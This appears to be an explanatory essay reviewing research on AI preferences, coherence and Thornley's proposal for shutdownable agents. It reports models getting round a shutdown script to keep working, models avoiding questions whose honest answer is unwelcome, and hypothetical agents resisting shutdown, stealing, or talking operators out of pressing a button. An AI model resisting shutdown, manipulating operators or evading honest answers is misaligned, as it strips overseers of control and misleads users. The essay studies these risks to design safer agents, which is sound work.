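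They also acknowledge that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked outright. Its neutral answers could reflect training to give the approved reply, or they could be its considered view, in which case the forced choices may be picking up stray associations. Which format matters more depends on how people use the model. An assistant asked about the value of lives can say they are equal, but a system allocating the last hospital bed has to choose a patient. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings rather than fitting curves, so their experiment does not directly test the ten-to-one rate.

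They also found that trivial format changes affect models' answers to questions about their values. They gave five models 180 survey questions, reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated across seven languages, different labels and phrasings, typing errors, and long stretches of unrelated software code.

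Both findings could be correct. A list that includes both $10 and a global catastrophe contains many easy comparisons, which keep the correlation high even if the format determines the answers to the close ones. The exchange rates may depend on close comparisons, so a high correlation across the whole list is limited evidence for those rates.

### Models of 2026

In the original study, models only said which outcome they preferred. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, required 20 models to do the task they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, picked one and answered it. In another, it picked one of two professional tasks and started work. More capable models again had fewer circular preferences, and their preferences were stronger.

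Some of the preferences were ones a developer would not want. Models strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. This feature lowered a question's estimated rating by 310 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, so a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one at the reference level only about 14 per cent of the time. A model that always avoided these questions would be more coherent than one that sometimes answered them, but less useful to people who need to hear the truth.

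Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a more demanding test of coherence and found much less of it. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the original outcomes and wrote three better and three worse versions of each, keeping only the sets that another model, GPT-5.5, ranked in the intended order. One set runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of someone's life. They then asked models to choose between each of the seven versions and each of 30 other outcomes, repeating each question 20 times. A model passed if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improved.

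Models passed 59.5 per cent of the time, averaged over 16 model settings. But when they compared the versions directly, they correctly judged which was better 97.3 per cent of the time on average. In an example from the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, one model's chance of choosing a person's happiness over saving an alligator fell at two points as the happiness became more intense.

| Model | Passed without written reasoning | Passed with written reasoning |
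|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped every model in the GPT-5.4 family, but the mid-sized one did best. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence does not simply increase with model size. They add that developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

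The test is stricter than transitivity. Suppose a model chooses one version over saving the alligator 84 per cent of the time, and a better version 73 per cent of the time. This model fails the test, but its preferences aren't circular, because it prefers both versions to saving the alligator. It could also have a utility function of the kind fitted earlier. If the mean advantage rises from 1 to 1.2 while the combined variance rises from 1 to 4, the predicted share falls from Φ(1) = 0.84 to Φ(0.6) = 0.73. So a model can have a low pass rate but few circular preferences.

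The test is also too easy in one way, because a model that always chose the alligator would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest partly because its choices changed little as the versions improved. But some failures are more than harmless dips, since Ajayi and colleagues report that models often choose decisively and still contradict themselves across versions. Pass rates were also much lower for outcomes about religion and personal freedom than for those about saving lives and species, which suggests that coherence on one subject is a poor guide to coherence on another.

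### Do preferred outcomes motivate a model?

A model might rank outcomes coherently without doing anything to bring them about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested seven recent models for this, including GPT-5.4 mini. They fitted utilities as before, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices on average. They then asked each model to enter a competition by writing essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without seeing which outcome was at stake.

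| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Added plea for effort against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95 per cent interval for the first comparison runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so there is no sign that models worked harder for outcomes they preferred. The models could have improved their work, since a plea for effort had a large effect. They also responded to consequences, writing worse when winning would fund something harmful. That effect may come from training against helping with harmful projects rather than from the models' own rankings.

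The models may have failed to act on their rankings because they didn't believe in the sponsor. If they did believe in it, that failure may be a safeguard, much as Jo's failure to settle on a weapon protected Jay. A model that places unequal value on lives is less dangerous if it doesn't act on its ranking, so training it to act consistently on its preferences could make it behave worse.

Despite these results, preferences may still affect some behaviour. Choosing a task was itself behaviour in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed. Unequal values might therefore affect whom a model recommends helping, even if they don't affect how hard it works.

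### Systematic and random error

Another line of research uses "incoherence" in a different sense. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail in the same way each time or unpredictably. They run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are all random.

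Variance in an agent's answers is independent of whether its preferences satisfy the axioms. The trader with circular preferences violates them, but her answers would have no variance if she always answered the same way. A student who is indifferent among the answers to an exam question and guesses at random has high variance without violating any axiom.

A lower share of random error can also accompany more harm. Suppose two agents pay invoices that should each be $100.

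| Agent | Payment | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence | Typical net error on 1,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $90 or $110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | about $316 |
| Second | always $105 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0% | $5,000 |

The second agent is more accurate on each invoice and has no random error, but it costs its owner far more because its mistakes never cancel out. Random mistakes are worse in other settings. If any payment above $108 overdrew the account and forced a factory to close, the first agent would soon make such a payment and the second never would.

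Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning could just mean that the questions were harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were more random.

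In Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size, so error-incoherence rose.

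Error-incoherence can therefore rise even when a model improves. If bias² falls from 60 to 10 and variance from 40 to 20, error-incoherence rises from 40 to 67 per cent, although the total error falls from 100 to 30. Averaging several answers reduces the variance. With four independent answers, the variance in this example would fall from 20 to 5 and error-incoherence to 33 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern with o4-mini, but point out that an agent acting in the world often can't undo its actions and try again. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

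Hägele and colleagues expect advanced systems on complex tasks to fail more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this best for tasks with a clear correct answer, where they believe training rewarded roughly the right thing. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, greater capability would shrink every other source of error and leave mainly the mistake built into the training. Such a model would have low error-incoherence because it would reliably do the wrong thing.

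## Artificial agents designed to accept being shut down

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences, which violate one of the preference axioms. He thinks this would make the agents let people switch them off even if they had learned bad goals. An older argument implies that the agents would not keep such preferences, because a capable agent would come to satisfy all the axioms.

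### The argument from exploitation

The argument goes like this:

1. Unless an agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will choose as if they maximised expected utility.

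An essay from AI Impacts reconstructs the underlying thought as advice that, whatever you care about, you do best to give things consistent numerical values and maximise the expected total. People who accept the conclusion often add that agents that follow this advice are likely to acquire power and resist being shut down.

Writers on AI safety have often attributed the first premise to "coherence theorems". In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley examined the theorems they cite and found that none of them states it.

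| Result | What it establishes | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | An agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms | A reason why violating an axiom leads to losses |
| Dutch book arguments | Credences that violate the probability axioms allow a sure loss | Some constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Some constraint on preferences |
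| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility for some probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

The title overstates the case, because these are real theorems and some of them do connect avoiding a certain kind of loss with a certain kind of coherence. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) tries to clear up confusions about such arguments with another small theorem, about environments where each action fully determines what happens next. But nothing in the table rules out an advanced agent with incomplete preferences.

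Money pumps are the remaining argument. Johan Gustafsson published a pump for each axiom in 2022, but his pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume that the agent's preferences are complete. He also concludes that the axioms are requirements of rationality, whereas the argument about AI depends on capable agents actually satisfying them.

### A money pump for incomplete preferences

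Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg does not change this. The agent then has a preferential gap between the two rather than being indifferent, so its preferences are incomplete.

Let A be the egg and a dollar, A− the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It starts with A and knows that two offers are coming:

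1. B in exchange for A;
2. if it accepts, A− in exchange for B.

The agent's preferences allow it to accept both swaps, which would leave it with A− when it could have kept A. If it chose at random at each swap, it would do this a quarter of the time. But it can refuse either swap without acting against any preference, unlike the trader with circular preferences, who preferred each new painting to the one she had.

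Thornley suggests that the agent follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, it refuses A− and keeps the album. It did not prefer A− to the album, so this choice does not go against its preferences.

He also proves that the policy never forces the agent to act against a preference, provided that its preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent gave up A for a later choice between B and C. The policy could force it to act against a preference only by ruling out B, which it likes less than A, and leaving C, which it likes less than B. By transitivity, the agent also prefers A to C, so an agent that foresaw this would have kept A. Without that foresight, the guarantee fails, because the agent might give up A and then find that everything still on offer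 is worse.

Gustafsson objects that it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on past events. An agent that had inherited the album might well swap it for the egg, while the agent that gave up A for the album refuses the same swap. The objection fits Thornley's later work especially well, where he defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. By this definition, the agent that always keeps the album prefers it to the egg, but only because of its history.

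Thornley does not need to deny that such an agent is irrational. An engineer only has to know whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, which is clearly possible. An agent trained to do so is safe from this money pump, so it has no reason to complete its preferences to protect itself. If Gustafsson is right, then, the agent violates a requirement of rationality but loses nothing by it. Completeness may also not be a requirement at all, as Dietrich and colleagues argued from the limits of reasoning.

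### Why an agent would interfere with its shutdown button

Thornley's shutdown problem is to design agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, that do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and that otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out a theorem that Thornley proved in 2024. An agent can leave the button alone, try to stop anyone from pressing it, or try to press it. The theorem assumes that:

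- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available;
- its preferences are transitive;
- it prefers a higher chance of a better outcome;
- it does not mind shifting probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent;
- it predicts its later choices and takes them into account;
- it does not care whether it has interfered with the button, only about what follows.

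If such an agent prefers the outcome it expects with the button unpressed, it will always try to prevent a press, and if it prefers the one it expects with the button pressed, it will always try to press it. For example, if the chance of a press is 50 per cent when the agent does nothing, trying to prevent it might lower the chance to 10 per cent, and trying to press the button might raise it to 90 per cent.

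| Value if unpressed | Value if pressed | Prevent | Leave alone | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | **9.4** | 7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.6 | 7 | **9.4** |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Only the agent in the last row has no reason to interfere, and the slightest improvement to either prospect would give it one. The same is true of any agent with complete preferences that prefers neither prospect, because it must be indifferent between them. An agent with complete preferences will therefore nearly always have some reason to interfere.

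Thorstad doubts the last assumption. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise want to keep running until someone asks it to stop, and then want to stop, either because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm or because the agent cares about respecting people's wishes. Thornley worries that training may not produce an agent like this. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour, the agent might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and nobody can reliably check what it has learned. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly trained agent could still care enough about people not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

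Experiments on whether language models accept being shut down have had mixed results. In tests that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and kept solving problems 88 to 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad thinks the resistance is weak evidence about catastrophic cases, since no model in Schlatter's tests was about to do any significant harm.

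Thornley offers his proposal as a third line of defence, for cases where developers have failed both to give an agent good goals and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. It could therefore be useful even if Thorstad is right about most agents.

### Preferences only between lives of the same length

A trajectory is, roughly, a possible life of an agent, from when it starts until it receives the signal to shut down. Thornley wants agents to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

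An agent that satisfies POST and cares only about paperclips prefers making ten in a week to making nine. But it has no preference between making one paperclip in a week and making a million in a year, and no number of extra paperclips in either option would create a preference. If the agent were indifferent between the two, one extra paperclip in either would be enough.

One might expect this agent to toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that outside training it will never choose between definite lengths. A competent agent gives every length at least some probability whatever it does, because an agent that gave a length zero probability could never learn from evidence that it was wrong. Its options are therefore gambles over the same possible lengths, and it can have preferences between those. To work out which ones, Thornley adds further conditions:

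- The agent has preferences only between gambles that give some chance to exactly the same lengths. This follows from POST and three milder conditions.
- If the agent lacks a preference between outcomes, it will not pay to make some of them more likely. If you had no preference among the flavours on a prize wheel, you would not bribe the ice-cream seller to bias it.
- Given more than two options, the agent never chooses one if it prefers another that is available. It picks at random among the rest.

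The first two conditions imply what Thornley calls neutrality. If one option is better than another given some length, and at least as good given every other length, the agent always chooses it, regardless of how the options affect the chances of each length.

Suppose the paperclip agent knows that people want to shut it down. By resisting, it would give up one paperclip now but become much more likely to reach a second step, where it would make two more.

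| | Total if shut down after one step | Total if shut down after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent allows it, because doing so yields one more paperclip in each column. The neutral agent's goal is no better than the other agent's, but its operators can stop it because its preferences violate completeness.

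The general result also assumes that, for every way of resisting shutdown, the agent has a way of allowing it that is at least as good for each length and better for some. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use to pursue its goals.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument against paying taxes, which says that whether or not you end up in jail, you will wish you had kept the money. The argument ignores that paying keeps you out of jail. Thornley responds to a similar example that it works only because you would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, whereas his agent has no preference between a short life and a long one. This means the agent commits no fallacy, but Thorstad also thinks that it often *should* prefer the longer life, because it could do more good in it.

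### What else the agent gives up

Neutrality doesn't determine what an agent should choose when one option is better for some lengths and another is better for others. For example, an agent trying to increase its user's bank balance might be able to earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 at the next step if it is still running. To settle such cases, Thornley assumes that the agent satisfies all four preference axioms among gambles of any single length, and adds transitivity, a weak form of independence and a way to compare utilities across lengths. He proves that the agent then adds up its expected utility for each length and ignores how likely the lengths are. Adding the results for shutdown before and after the next step, taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. An agent that chooses this way has complete preferences among the options it will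 actually face. Its preferences have gaps only when it compares different lengths, as it does in training.

But the agent still violates independence. Consider two gambles:

- X gives one paperclip in total if the agent runs for one step and six if it runs for two, with a 20 per cent chance of two steps.
- Y gives one and five, with an 80 per cent chance of two steps.

A neutral agent prefers X to Y. But its preference changes if a coin flip decides whether it gets the gamble it chose or Z, in which it always runs for two steps and makes one paperclip. When it runs for two steps, it now makes about 1.8 paperclips on average if it chose X and 2.8 if it chose Y. Y is much more likely than X to run for two steps, so Z lowers Y's average less. The agent therefore prefers Y, although the chance of Z is the same either way.

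This creates a loophole. Before a coin toss, the agent may want to build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands one way, even though the agent would not resist after seeing the result. Thornley replies that such arrangements also use resources, and that the agent would choose the version that uses the fewest, which people would probably notice. That makes resistance to shutdown less likely but does not rule it out.

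A related problem arises when surviving would give the agent evidence about itself. Suppose that reaching the second step after resisting would show that the agent is powerful enough to make ten paperclips there. If it adds up its totals for each length, resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10 and allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4, so it resists. Thornley answers that surviving after *barely* resisting would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting, and in his example it raises its chance of reaching the second step only from 10 to 10.01 per cent.

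### Training agents to choose lengths at random

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested whether agents can learn the required pattern of choice by training simple ones to collect coins on a small grid. In their main example, a round ends after four moves unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can collect is worth 2 in the short round and 3 in the long round.

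Each agent played the same grid 64 times in a series, with no way of telling which round it was in. For collecting a coin of value *c*, it received a reward of

λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *i* is the number of the current round, *N* is how many earlier rounds in the series had the same length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most it could have collected in a round of that length. The researchers set λ at 0.9. If the first four rounds were all long, the reward for a fifth long round is multiplied by 0.9² = 0.81, and the reward for a short one by 0.9⁻² = 1.23. The agent would like to alternate, but it does not know what it did before. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

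The researchers trained ten agents this way and ten with an ordinary reward, for 131,072 rounds each. They measured randomness by the entropy of the chosen lengths, which here runs from 0 (always the same length) to 1 (each length half the time). They measured usefulness as the share of the coins available at its chosen length that the agent collected.

| Reward | Randomness of length | Usefulness |
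|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| Discounted for repeated lengths | 0.995 | 0.900 |

A score of 0.199 corresponds to choosing the long round about 97 per cent of the time. In another grid, the researchers left out the division by *m* and varied the relative value of the coins for the two round lengths. Randomness stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times as much as the other.

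Thornley and colleagues conclude that making agents shutdownable may have only a small downside, since both groups learned to collect coins about equally fast. But as Thorstad points out, their measure of usefulness doesn't take off points for choosing the short round, so an agent can get a perfect score while missing many coins. In the main example, an agent that chose each length half the time would collect 2.5 on average instead of 3, and the loss could be far larger if the long round offered more. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because an agent that simply maximised coins would have to prefer the longer round.

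These agents chose only between options where the time until shutdown was fixed, so the experiment could not show whether they would refuse to give something up for a better chance of a later shutdown. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They trained two small language models with the discounted reward, then put them in an unfamiliar setting where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

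| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | fell from 0.62 to 0.30 | fell from 0.42 to 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest answer | fell from 0.59 to 0.01 | fell from 0.53 to 0.00 |

This is progress, but these models still paid with average probabilities of 0.30 and 0.23, whereas a neutral agent would never pay. In a version of the study with four models, Cullen and colleagues report that the share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than after training with a conventional reward. Thornley expects competent agents to satisfy his further conditions without special training, and these results only partly support that expectation.

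### Conduct before the shutdown

An agent that never resists shutdown can still do harm while it is running. In Thornley's example, an agent that works to increase its user's bank balance can either earn $1 honestly or steal $2. If it steals, it will probably be shut down before it can earn another $100.

| | Total if shut down after one step | Total if shut down after two steps | Chance of a second step |
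|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 99% |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 1% |

Stealing is better by a dollar in both columns, so a neutral agent steals. An agent that maximised its user's expected balance would choose to work, since working is worth $100 on average and stealing $3. The neutral agent behaves worse because it ignores the chance of shutdown, but ignoring that chance also makes it safe to switch off.

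Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. If the retrained agent values stealing at $0 instead of $2, it will choose to work. He thinks this gives developers as many attempts as they need, provided that they train POST successfully the first time. The reply is convincing for a theft of $2, but much less so for an act that does irreversible harm before anyone shuts the agent down.

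Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that an agent can be rational without maximising expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. Thornley's conditions do not determine this either, beyond requiring that the agent not value resisting shutdown for its own sake. He counts this permissiveness as an advantage because it makes it easier to train agents to meet the conditions.

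### Fixed constraints

A fixed rule against stealing would stop the agent without retraining. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, proposes giving AI systems such rules, which forbid certain acts however much good they might do. He argues that if a system concludes that it should kill millions of people, it is far more likely that something has gone wrong with the system than that we would want it to go ahead.

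Such a system ranks its options first by how well they respect its duties, and uses expected value only to break ties. It may prefer that nobody press its shutdown button, but it has a duty not to interfere and a duty to comply. Developers therefore do not have to balance its preferences exactly. But they would have to state the duties very precisely, because Barrington expects the system to look for loopholes. An agent forbidden to touch the button might, for example, talk its operator out of pressing it. This is why Thornley wants a simpler condition. A rule that lets an agent keep users happy so that they leave it running, but forbids it to manipulate them for the same purpose, has to capture a good deal of what people care about.

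Absolute rules also need a way to handle risk, since almost anything an agent does has a tiny chance of killing someone. Barrington proposes rounding the expected violation of duty, so that very small risks count as zero. In his example, Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber with one of its 100 chambers loaded. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If the loaded chamber is lined up with the barrel, firing would kill Amber, but not firing would lead to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is lined up, pulling the trigger would only frighten her.

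If Ronnie knew that the loaded chamber was in line, he would have to refuse, because of his duty. If he knew that it wasn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber by pulling the trigger. But he doesn't know, and if he treats a 1 per cent risk of killing as zero, he pulls the trigger because he might save many lives. This violates the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, which says that if you ought to do something whichever of two possibilities is true, you ought to do it. He even has a reason not to check the gun, since he would refuse to fire whatever he found. Barrington maintains that such agents can still pursue their goals effectively and will face no pressure to abandon their duties.

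Rounding a 1 per cent risk down to zero would also allow an agent to take 100 such risks one after another, which would probably kill someone. Barrington suggests rounding less generously for an agent that has already taken risks. The agent's permissible choices would then depend on its past, and Gustafsson finds that dependence irrational in the agent that refuses to trade its album for the egg.
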